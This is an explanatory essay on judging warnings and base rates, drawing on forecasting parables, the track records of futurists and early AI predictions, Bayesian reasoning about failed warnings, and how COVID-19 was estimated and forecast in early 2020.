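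Yudkowsky thinks people are stuck, the evidence will stay unclear until nearly the end, and the only choice is whether to act anyway. Grace thinks people tend towards nonchalance but still respond to evidence, so they should correct for that tendency and keep watching. She does not think the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to rush into action. Her account fits the history of past risks better, but it leaves the problem of speed, and she admits that the process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". If a society takes an extra two weeks of discussion to become concerned, the delay makes almost no difference to ozone depletion, but in an outbreak that doubles every three days, cases multiply about 25 times in those two weeks.

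Grace also questions whether the students were hiding fear specifically. She expects she would find it just as hard to leave a silent room if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, and she finds wearing a cape in public about as awkward as wearing a heavy-duty respirator. Her reluctance looks like a general dislike of standing out. The groups also may not have been wrong, because the smoke was harmless. People may be too jumpy when alone, and being with others may calm them.

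Social pressure can also push people to act. The first person to leave a building bears all the embarrassment, and each departure makes the next one easier. Once a crowd has gathered in the car park, its members approve of one another's alarm and look down on the people still inside, so leaving becomes a way to conform. The same pressure that leads people to ignore real dangers can therefore lead them to react to false ones, and the number of worried people, whether small or large, is a poor guide to the danger.

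Grace and Falkovich both recommend deciding in advance when to act. Someone who decides in January how many cases would make them stay at home looks prudent, and when cases reach that number in March, they are only following their plan.

### The expert and the rock

Scott Alexander describes people who, unlike the students in the smoke, have a duty to watch for danger. He imagines a security guard at a pillow shop who hears a noise every so often. It is always the wind, so the guard stops getting up to check. The guard is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because his judgement could matter only on the night of a robbery. A rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do as well. The same goes for a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing, and for a futurist who says that no invention will change everything. Alexander calls these rules "heuristics that almost always work".

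He then explains how such people might end up in charge. In his example, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year, and a queen employs experts to watch it. Honest experts sometimes report that the lava looks strange, while others secretly consult a rock with "the volcano is not erupting" written on it. Each time a warning comes to nothing, the queen punishes whoever gave it, grumbles at those who were unsure and promotes the confident deniers. When the volcano erupts five hundred years later, only deniers are left.

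A queen who reigns for thirty years has a 97% chance of never seeing an eruption, so she will almost certainly never see the deniers proved wrong. Even over the full five hundred years, the chance of no eruption is about 61%.

Alexander ends with the people who listen to these experts. Suppose you are 99.9% sure, from the base rate alone, that the volcano will stay quiet. Several experts say they have looked into it and agree, so you become 99.999% sure. Your odds have gone from 999:1 to about 100,000:1, which treats the experts' agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100.

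Two honest watchers could supply enough evidence to raise your confidence that the volcano won't erupt from 99.9% to 99.999%. If each would wrongly give the all-clear before only one eruption in ten, an all-clear is about ten times as probable when no eruption is coming, and two independent all-clears are about 100 times as probable. But an expert who consults the rock gives the all-clear whether or not an eruption is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and even a thousand such experts should leave your confidence at 99.9%. If you move to 99.999% anyway, you are treating a danger of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 100,000.

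These are parables, and Alexander doesn't count how many real experts behave like this, but the arithmetic holds either way. It helps to ask what the experts would have said if something were about to happen before giving weight to their consensus that nothing will.

### When the rock is right

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, replied in *Rock is Strong* that the rock is more useful than Alexander suggests. It would help a nervous new guard who thinks every noise has an even chance of being a burglar. A guard with a rock will still notice smashing glass, so in practice he follows the rule until the evidence is overwhelming, which may be about right for a pillow shop. His employer probably hired him to deter thieves and satisfy the insurer anyway.

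Mowshowitz uses invented figures to illustrate the doctor's case. At two patients an hour over forty years, she sees 160,000 people. If she misses three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have cured, she fails one patient in 80,000. The comparison also has to include the many needless tests and treatments she spares the others. Following the rule is the right policy when the burden of checking outweighs the harm from the rare miss.

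Mowshowitz treats warnings similarly. In another of Alexander's parables, a port's weatherman never predicts a hurricane, and the ships keep sailing until a hurricane sinks them. Mowshowitz supposes that when the other forecasters warn of a hurricane, the chance of one is still only 2%. Then 49 out of 50 cancelled voyages would be cancelled unnecessarily, and the town may well be richer for ignoring the warnings. If the chance is 20%, the weatherman should be fired. Mowshowitz adds that the calculation looks very different if the hurricane stands for something that could kill everyone.

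He also doubts that many of these rules are right 99.9% of the time. "Your perpetual motion machine doesn't work" is that reliable, but "this proposed COVID-19 treatment doesn't work" might be right 90% of the time or less, and a sceptic who treats the two alike will be too confident about the second. Even an accurate percentage can mislead. A former lifeguard who commented on the post estimated that the chance of someone drowning at any one glance at the pool was about 1 in 100,000. A lifeguard who always assumed nobody was drowning would have been right 99.999% of the time, but at least one child would have died.

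In the volcano story, Mowshowitz blames the queen. She said she wanted warnings but rewarded reassurance, so her experts reassured her. He thinks she should judge each warning on the evidence behind it, even when no eruption follows. She should also grow suspicious if too many years pass without an alarm, and occasionally plant a false sign near the crater to see who reports it. Although eruptions are rare, this last test can expose the deniers within a single reign.

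### Journalists, officials, forecasters and investors

Alexander's queen hands out every reward herself. Real professions punish different errors, and the evidence about them is testimony and inference rather than experiment.

At least one journalist has admitted to holding back in print. Zucker, in *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, recounts that Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, told her family in early February 2020 to plan for quarantine. In print that month she wrote only that there was too much uncertainty to reassure people, and that deaths could reach the tens of thousands. She explained in late March that she had not wanted to sound alarmist or to get ahead of public health officials, who were still calling the risk low when she wrote the article. A reader who treated her article and the officials' statements as independent opinions would have counted one opinion twice. Mowshowitz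 suspects that columnists risk even less when they mock an unpopular idea, since hardly anyone holds it against them if the idea turns out to be right.

Officials who issue a warning face immediate disruption that everybody can see. If people act on the warning and prevent the harm, it may even look false afterwards. Zucker describes an imbalance in which the harm from speaking up is immediate and concentrated on the person who does it, while the harm from silence comes later and falls on everyone. This plausibly explains why officials hedge, but it implies that they will always be too cautious about speaking, and governments sometimes overreact. Standing rules may help because, as Grace points out, someone who writes an evacuation policy years ahead doesn't look scared, and the officials who later enforce it are only following procedure.

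Mowshowitz expects the first big change to ruin a forecaster who always says "nothing will change." That is true under logarithmic scoring, where giving 0% to an event that happens brings an infinite penalty. Under the Brier score, a long run of correct denials can outweigh the error, as it would have for someone who always predicted "no tornado" in Finley's data. Most pundits aren't scored at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' political forecasts over decades, found that the more famous experts were less accurate. Zucker attributes this to television and newspapers preferring confident guests, though a correlation can't show whether the fame or the inaccuracy came first.

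Fear of embarrassment explains investors' behaviour least well. Falkovich thought that traders would rather forgo billions than look strange, but investors can sell shares without telling anyone. They more likely wait because they defer to the market price. In mid-February 2020 Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obviously looming pandemic. By Falkovich's account, most people who answered thought that prices ought to be falling, and most then trusted the prices over their own judgement. Trusting prices is usually wise, because a price pools the opinions of many people with money at stake, but it stops working when too many of those people follow the price instead of the news. Mowshowitz gives another reason for the bankers of 2008, who could bet that house prices would always rise because they expected a bailout if prices fell.

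The stock market reached a record high in early 2020, after the World Health Organization had declared a global emergency. This casts some doubt on Zucker's hope that prediction markets, where people bet on events, will break the habit of assuming that nothing ever happens. He reasons that a lazy consensus should give way once people can make money by betting against it, but there was far more money in the stock market than in any prediction market.

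## How often do predictions of dramatic change fail?

In Scott Alexander's parable, a rock that dismisses every prediction of dramatic change is right 99.9% of the time, a figure he made up for illustration. Researchers who score old predictions about technology often find that between a third and a half came true, so a rock that dismissed them all would often have been wrong. But most of those predictions concern particular inventions, such as communications satellites, and few are about an imminent change to life as a whole. Predictions of human-level AI made before 2000 are closer to this kind, and most of the famous ones did not come true by the dates given.

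### Novelists and professional futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future, excluding those famous for having been right. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes how he tried to answer that question. He commissioned Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts.

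Arb gathered about a third of the three men's non-fiction, pulled out every prediction it could find that bore on technology, and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, ignoring the ambiguous | Share right of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
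| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground traffic to float a foot or two above the road.

Karnofsky uses the more generous percentages, which ignore the ambiguous cases. There are also problems with the scoring. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. Arb also graded how difficult each prediction had been, and Asimov and Clarke surprisingly did slightly better on the difficult ones (10 of 21 and 14 of 24) than on the rest. Hindsight may have influenced these grades, because the scorers knew how things had turned out and their description of the top grade includes the word "prescient", which people seldom use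 for a wrong prediction. But the grading can't have favoured every author, since Heinlein got only 1 of his 17 difficult predictions right.

Another scorer might also have produced different numbers. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model repeat Arb's work on one of Asimov's articles. Ten of the predictions it found matched ones on Arb's list, and it gave only seven of those the same score, even after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring its results closer to Arb's. The better of the two models he tried found 12 to 17 predictions in the article, depending on the run.

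Professional forecasters have done about as well as the novelists. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that eight experts later rated the forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included "pervasive business use of computers", and the worst-rated included human hibernation.

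Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They rated a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list were even more likely. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Karnofsky doesn't dispute this, but he points out that a very overconfident forecaster can still be right often enough to be worth hearing.

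The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many bolder predictions in 1999. According to Karnofsky, volunteers judged about half of those for 2009 to be true or nearly true, but among those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The success rate depends heavily on how strictly the predictions are judged. On a strict reading, 4 of the 59 ratable predictions on one Wikipedia list (7%) came true, while Kurzweil has claimed a success rate of 86%.

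### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and commissioned one of his own. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from any of them.

Many forecasts are too vague to score as right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. It came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Under strict scoring, precise forecasts can count as wrong even when they were accurate enough to plan around. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, when the true figure was about 370.

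Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone recorded what an ordinary educated person would have guessed at the time. Without those guesses for comparison, a 45% success rate could reflect great foresight about surprising events or poor judgement about obvious ones.

Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoids most of these faults. People often cite it as proof that experts do little better than chance when predicting more than five years ahead. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less than that claim had led him to assume. Tetlock asked questions about events up to 25 years ahead, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005.

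### Early predictions of human-level AI

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects the best-known failures. Six of them date from before 1990:

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion "within ten years" | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years late |
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines will be able to do "any work a man can do" | Not true by 1985, or yet |
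| I. J. Good, 1965 | A machine of more than human intelligence is "more probable than not" before 2000 | Did not happen by 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" within a generation | Not solved by 1997 |
| Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Did not exist by 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers with "humanlike abilities" by around 2010 | Computers grew as fast as he expected, but did not have the abilities |

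All six predictions missed their dates, but the chess prediction came true later. Minsky's machine with the general intelligence of an average person arguably exists now, nearly half a century late. Simon's doesn't, since there is plenty of physical work that no machine can do. Preparing for any of these in the 1970s would have been wasted effort, but it would also have been a mistake to conclude that none of them would ever happen.

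Some failed predictions count less than others against the people who made them. Good said only that his machine was more likely than not to be built, and an event with a 55% chance of happening fails to happen 45% of the time. Minsky later disputed the words a magazine attributed to him in 1970, according to Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*.

Moravec predicted the hardware correctly but not what it would achieve. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) would call this a confusion of *grind* with *insight*. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, such as faster chips, and people can often predict it. Insight depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. A forecast that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed assumes that no new ideas are needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often failed to argue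 for this assumption.

These six quotations are a poor guide to what researchers believed at the time. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take computers to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists answers from his poll, of which 29% were twenty years or less and 71% were fifty years or more. About one in sixty was ten years or less, so the view attributed to Minsky was rare, and people repeat it partly because it was so wrong.

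The early public predictions were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) found that all six of the very early predictions in a larger collection put human-level AI less than 30 years away, which was the collection's median. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it 1.6% of the time. One likely reason is that early researchers underestimated how long it would take to find out how people think. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* cites a history of the field, according to which most of them expected this to take only years.

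### Is AI always twenty years away?

That larger collection is the source of a popular claim that experts always put AI about twenty years off and know no more about it than anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala started with 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. About a third of the expert predictions, 21 of 62, put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Predictions fifty years apart were common. (They also tested the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the joke fails.)

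The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them, and 54% of those from researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the AGI researchers do seem to have been the most optimistic. They may have known more, or optimists may have been more likely to choose that work.

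Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked just like the rest, which suggests that predictions had not improved. But a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, and short-range predictions reach their dates first, so the failures should have shorter ranges than the collection as a whole even if forecasters never changed their habits. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that the resemblance, if anything, points to a difference between old and new predictions, but 15 failures are too few to settle the question.

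Differing definitions also complicate every count of this kind. Grace (2015), in *Update on all the AI predictions*, found that some people use "human-level AI" to mean an almost perfect replica of a person, and others use it to mean software that can undercut a human worker. Two people who name the same year may therefore have in mind milestones that would be reached decades apart.

### Why there is no single base rate

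Suppose somebody warns that a new technology will transform the economy within twenty years. If we judge the warning by the record of Asimov's difficult predictions, it has about an even chance of being right. The chance is about one in four if we use Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, 6% if we use Heinlein's difficult predictions, and zero if we use the six AI predictions in the table. All of these are past predictions about technology by well-known people, and we can't tell from the success rates which group the new warning most resembles.

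Even a well-chosen frequency may not give the right probability. Beck points out that if 5% of a population has red hair, a person picked at random has a 5% chance of having it, but if North Korea had tested a long-range missile in 5% of past years, the chance of a test next year could be very different, because a government decides whether to test and its reasons change. Predictions about technology are more like the missile case, because the state of the science in 1965 doesn't set a fixed limit on what is possible in 2026.

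The record is also a biased sample. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions includes only predictions that failed or are still open, so its failure rate among settled cases is 100% by design. Vague predictions are left out of the record because nobody can score them. People also seldom collect failed predictions that nothing would change. Armstrong and Sotala quote one from a Boeing engineer, who said of an airliner with room for ten people that nobody would ever build a bigger one. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) is unusual in that two of its five case studies cover critics of AI, Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle.

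The range is so wide that the base rate is most useful for challenging people who are nearly certain. None of the broad samples supports dismissing a technology forecast with 99.9% confidence, and none supports Kahn and Wiener's 90%. Samples of claims that all of society is about to change are so small that they offer little guidance beyond scepticism about the date.

### What does a failed warning prove?

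When a warning fails, people tend to take both the danger and the person who gave the warning less seriously. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* explains why this can be a mistake, using the example of a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor says that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

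An example with invented numbers shows the patient's mistake. Suppose the fatal dose is equally likely to be anywhere up to 2,000 mg. The first dose, 100 mg, then carries a 5% risk. Once he has survived 500 mg, the fatal dose must be between 500 and 2,000 mg, so the last dose, 1,000 mg, carries a 33% risk. The fourth warning therefore deserves the most attention, even though the first three did not come true.

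Alexander's main numerical example is about the war in Ukraine. Suppose you consider two theories equally likely. Under the first, each new type of weapon the West sends has a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon. Under the second, the chance is zero. The West then sends three new types, and Russia doesn't use a nuclear weapon. The probability of that outcome was 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94%, under the first theory and 100% under the second. The odds move from 1:1 to 0.94:1, so the first theory is still 48.5% likely. The West would have to send 109 new types without a nuclear response to bring it below 10%.

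A theory that makes a stronger claim loses credibility much faster. The table starts each theory at even odds against one that says the event can't happen:

| Chance of the event each time, according to the theory | Belief in the theory after 1 quiet event | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 10% |
| 98% | 2% | 0.0008% | practically 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

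If an event doesn't happen by a predicted date, that refutes the claim that it would certainly happen by then, but not the weaker claim that it will happen some day. When Simon and Newell's chess prediction failed in 1968, that was good evidence that they were wrong about how quickly the field was moving, but very poor evidence that computers would never play championship chess.

Alexander accepts that some people who repeatedly give warnings deserve to be ignored. His example is Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. Suppose you think the chance is negligible and Penny says 90%. If you trust her judgement as much as your own, you might settle on 45%. After three Republican victories with no dictatorship, your estimate should fall to 0.09%. He says this case differs from the drug because there is no reason the danger must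 rise from one election to the next until it becomes certain. A drug always becomes toxic at some dose, and an old man's chance of dying rises every year, even if pundits have repeatedly been wrong that his death was imminent.

He treats AI like the drug because he thinks AI must become powerful, and so potentially dangerous, at some level of technology. Critics of a Californian AI safety bill had argued that earlier fears about smaller models proved groundless. He replies that each harmless model shows only that the threshold for danger, if there is one, is higher. That is a sound answer to the critics, but it gives no reason to think the threshold is near. Someone who expects AI progress to stall would also reject his premise that the danger keeps rising.

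Any forecaster whose prediction failed could also use this argument as an excuse, by saying afterwards that he had meant 2%. Stating the number in advance prevents this, because even small probabilities add up over many warnings. Someone who gives a hundred independent warnings at 2% each should expect about two of the events to happen. The chance that none will happen is 13%, and with two hundred such warnings it falls below 2%.

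### Ten failures and no success

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for estimating the chance of something that has rarely or never happened, the *rule of succession*. After n attempts, of which s succeeded,

chance that the next attempt succeeds = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

Ten failures and no success give 1/12, or about 8%. A hundred failures give about 1%.

The rule assumes that, before the first attempt, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Ten failures then nearly rule out the high rates but leave low ones plausible. Ten claims in a row would fail only once in 1,024 times if half of all such claims came true, but about 60% of the time if 5% did. The 8% is the average of all the possible rates, weighted by how well each one fits the ten failures.

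The starting assumption gives the first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for a perpetual motion machine and probably for most claims that everything is about to change. A more sceptical person might start at 1% and hold that estimate as firmly as if he had already seen one success in a hundred attempts. Ten failures would then lower his estimate to 0.9%. Two reasonable people can therefore look at the same record and reach estimates that differ by a factor of nine.

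The rule also needs a fair sample of similar attempts. Based on the six AI predictions in the table, it would give the next one a 1/8 (12.5%) chance of coming true, but that figure means little because Simon and Minsky helped make four of the six, and all six were listed because they failed. The rule does worst when each attempt goes further than the last. For the patient taking the drug, its estimate of the risk falls from 50% at the first dose to 20% at the fourth, while under the earlier assumptions the real risk rises from 5% to 33%.

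## What was known about COVID-19 in early 2020, and who acted on it?

By the end of January 2020, scientists had published good evidence that a new coronavirus was spreading from person to person in Wuhan, that each case was leading to two or three others, and that official counts covered only a small part of the outbreak. They did not know how deadly the virus was or how often people passed it on before feeling ill. Britain did not lock down until 23 March. Between those dates, some amateurs stocked up on food, and share prices hit a record. Some of the world's best forecasters gave a 3% chance to a case count that the world reached a month later.

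### Estimating an epidemic from its travellers

In mid-January the Chinese authorities had confirmed only a few dozen cases, but three infected people had turned up abroad, two in Thailand and one in Japan. On 17 January Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020) used those three cases to estimate the number in Wuhan in *Case estimates of COVID-19*, a report from Imperial College London. Flight and population data suggested that someone infected in Wuhan had a 1 in 574 chance of going overseas before seeking medical care, so three such travellers pointed to about 3 × 574, or 1,700, cases in the city. With only three travellers to go on, the range was wide, from 190 to more than 4,000. Within a week the team knew of seven travellers and raised its estimate to 4,000 in *Update case estimates COVID-19*.

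The team then estimated the *reproduction number*, the average number of people each case infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. On 25 January, *Transmissibility of 2019-nCoV* (Imai, Cori and colleagues, 2020) described thousands of simulated epidemics that began with a few dozen infections from animals. A reproduction number of 2.6 best matched 4,000 cases by 18 January. The team could get a number below 1 only by assuming that Wuhan had just 1,000 cases, that 200 of those people had caught the virus from animals, and that chance had favoured rapid spread.

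If each case infects R others, measures must prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission to shrink the outbreak. For an R of 2.6, that is 62%.

Other groups reached similar reproduction numbers from different data. Li, Guan and colleagues (2020) analysed the first 425 confirmed cases in Wuhan for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *Nowcasting and forecasting the potential domestic and international spread of the 2019-nCoV* (*The Lancet*, 2020), Wu, Leung and Leung worked from cases that had left the city, as the Imperial team had. SPI-M-O, the group of modellers who advise the British government, summarised the evidence in its *Consensus Statement on 2019 Novel Coronavirus (2019-nCoV)* (2020). The table also includes a later estimate from *High Contagiousness and Rapid Spread of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2* (Sanche, Lin and colleagues, 2020), based on travel data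 and case reports from across China.

| Estimate | Reproduction number | Transmission to prevent | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, 25 January | 2.6 (1.5–3.5) | 62% | none given |
| Li and colleagues, 29 January | 2.2 (1.4–3.9) | 55% | 7.4 days (4.2–14) |
| Wu and colleagues, 31 January | 2.68 (2.47–2.86) | 63% | 6.4 days (5.8–7.1) |
| SPI-M-O, 3 February | 2–3 | 50–67% | 3–5 days |
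| Sanche and colleagues, July | 5.7 (3.8–8.9) | 82% | 2.3–3.3 days |

The January papers agreed fairly well about the reproduction number, but the doubling time was much less certain than they suggested. An outbreak that doubles every 7.4 days grows about 17-fold in 30 days, while one that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold. Li and colleagues had few cases to work with, because they measured growth only up to 4 January to avoid later changes in awareness and testing. *Doubling Time of the COVID-19 Epidemic by Province, China* gives 2.5 days for the province around Wuhan between 20 January and 9 February, though wider testing may have made reported cases rise faster than infections.

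Wu and colleagues estimated that 75,815 people in greater Wuhan had caught the virus by 25 January, more than twelve times the number of cases confirmed in all of mainland China by 29 January. On 31 January, the day after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a global emergency, they warned that self-sustaining outbreaks in major cities around the world "could become inevitable" without large-scale public health measures, and called for plans that governments could carry out quickly.

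### Why SARS was a poor guide

The obvious comparison was with the two other new coronaviruses that had caused outbreaks since 2002, and it was reassuring. Both outbreaks had stayed small, with about 8,000 people infected by SARS and about 2,500 by MERS. In January one British expert told the Science Media Centre, which supplies scientists' comments to journalists, that experience with both had shown the country could manage the threat, though he saw "no room for complacency". A high reproduction number did not rule out containment. Li and colleagues noted that the figure for SARS had been around 3, and isolating patients had still stopped it.

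SARS was easier to stop because almost everyone who caught it became visibly ill, so health workers knew whom to isolate. The new virus seemed to cause many mild infections, and Imai and colleagues warned that finding those people would be extremely hard. On 3 February SPI-M-O concluded that isolation and contact tracing were unlikely to contain the virus if many people without symptoms could pass it on. Nobody yet knew whether they could, so four days later LSHTM's *Feasibility of controlling 2019-nCoV outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (2020) modelled outbreaks in which 0%, 15% or 30% of transmission happened before symptoms.

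Two problems biased early estimates of the fatality rate in opposite directions. Mild cases went uncounted, which made the disease look deadlier than it was, but deaths came about 15 days after the first symptoms, so counting only the deaths so far made it look milder. SPI-M-O thought the average fatality rate among people who fell ill was very unlikely to be above 3%. The cruise ship *Diamond Princess* provided a less biased sample. In late February, a reader of Jacob Falkovich's blog, Putanumonit, noted that 6 of the 706 people infected on board had died, and thought the death toll was unlikely to rise much. It soon reached 10, or 1.4% of those infected.

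This uncertainty mattered less than it might seem. Even at a fatality rate of 0.3%, a tenth of SPI-M-O's upper limit, about 100,000 people would die if half of Britain's 67 million people fell ill.

The lockdown of Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, began on 23 January. Governments seldom do that over a minor illness, so it was evidence that the danger was serious, and also that drastic measures could stop the virus. According to *Spatiotemporal analysis of COVID-19 outbreaks in Wuhan, China*, the reproduction number there fell below 1 on 8 February. Mainland China had reported 72,436 cases by 17 February, nearly all the cases in the world, and its total was starting to level off. In mid-February, the worldwide count therefore looked like the top of an S-curve, although a second and much larger curve was beginning.

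### What the case counts implied

The formula for the time to reach a threshold, T × log₂(L/N), applies to that second curve, cases outside China. China's total was settling at about 80,000, so the world would pass 200,000 cases when the other countries reached about 120,000. On 28 January Wu and colleagues counted 78 cases outside mainland China. The WHO's daily reports put the number outside China at about 1,100 on 20 February, 3,700 on 27 February and 44,000 on 12 March. The table projects forward from each date, assuming the latest growth rate continues.

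| Date | Cases outside China | Doubling time so far | World total passes 200,000 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 1,100 | 6 days (since 28 January) | 1 April |
| 27 February | 3,700 | 4 days (since 20 February) | 18 March |
| 12 March | 44,000 | 4 days (since 27 February) | 18 March |

If cases outside China had doubled every four days from 27 February, they would have grown from 3,700 to 120,000 in 4 × log₂(120,000/3,700), or 20 days, bringing the worldwide total to 200,000 on 18 March. The WHO's total passed 200,000 on 19 March. In his 27 February post, Falkovich thought that cases outside China were doubling every five days and speeding up slightly. At a steady five-day doubling time, the total would have reached 200,000 on 23 March.

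Simple arithmetic on public figures was therefore right to within a few days, three weeks ahead, though partly by luck. More than half of the cases outside China on 20 February were from the *Diamond Princess*, and the jump over the following week came largely from South Korea, Italy and Iran, where testing uncovered outbreaks that had been growing unnoticed. Some of the four-day doubling therefore came from testing that found existing infections. A week earlier, the same method had pointed to April, so the counts alone did not yet show how close the pandemic was.

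### The superforecasters' 3%

Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. On 20 February a group of them gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later, and after two weeks they had seen nothing to change their minds, according to the Winton Centre's *New blog*. They thought a total between 100,000 and 200,000 was most likely, and Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that their confidence in that range peaked at 96% in early March. The public version of the question, Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), closed on 19 March with the answer "More than 200,000".

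The range itself was a sensible choice on 20 February. If cases outside China had kept doubling every six days, there would have been about 30,000 outside China and about 110,000 worldwide by 20 March. The worldwide total could pass 200,000 by then only if cases outside China doubled about every 4.3 days. But that was well within the three to five days that SPI-M-O had estimated for the province around Wuhan, so 3% was too low a probability for the virus spreading as fast elsewhere as it had there.

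The 96% is harder to defend. Tamay's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus gives 89,197 cases worldwide on 2 March, which means roughly 9,000 outside China. Doubling every five days would have brought the worldwide total to about 190,000 by the deadline, so even slightly faster growth would have pushed it above the range.

By 13 March the superforecasters had raised the chance of more than 200,000 cases to 13%, but still gave the lower range an 86% chance. In its commentary, Eurasia Group noted that the count stood at 125,288, had risen by about 7,000 in a day, and "at this rate" would reach about 190,000 by the deadline. That is close to a straight-line projection, whereas doubling the cases outside China every five days gives a total of about 214,000. Eurasia Group also said that the spread of the virus and wider testing could easily push the total past 200,000.

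Three months later, *TIME* described the superforecasters' work as a success in *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020). The article mentions the forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 cases as part of their track record and adds that the world reached 200,000 one day before the deadline. *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022), published by Good Judgment, the company that employs them, repeats the phrase "eerily accurate". The forecast range was close and would have been right if the question had closed two days earlier, but the probability was poor. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance of more than 200,000 cases. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, that earns a Brier score of 0.94, which is worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

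One bad score can't show that a group is overconfident in general, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen. The superforecasters were also aware of the danger. Law describes how one of them, an official in the Denver mayor's office, told colleagues in January that the virus might crash the economy and got blank looks. Tetlock, a co-founder of Good Judgment, conceded to Law that the experts had been "really good at warning us about the fundamental danger".

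The people who wrote the forecasting questions underestimated the virus too. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) asked how many deaths the WHO would report by 1 June. The count was about 2,000 at the time, and by 15 March, eleven weeks before the June date, it had passed 5,500, the threshold for the winning answer.

### What specialists expected

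Infectious-disease modellers did not do much better on short-term numbers. For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed American modellers weekly from 18 February, and 41 took part at least once. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the next nine, overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving a net error of 2.5%. From 9 March, the modellers received feedback on their earlier forecasts.

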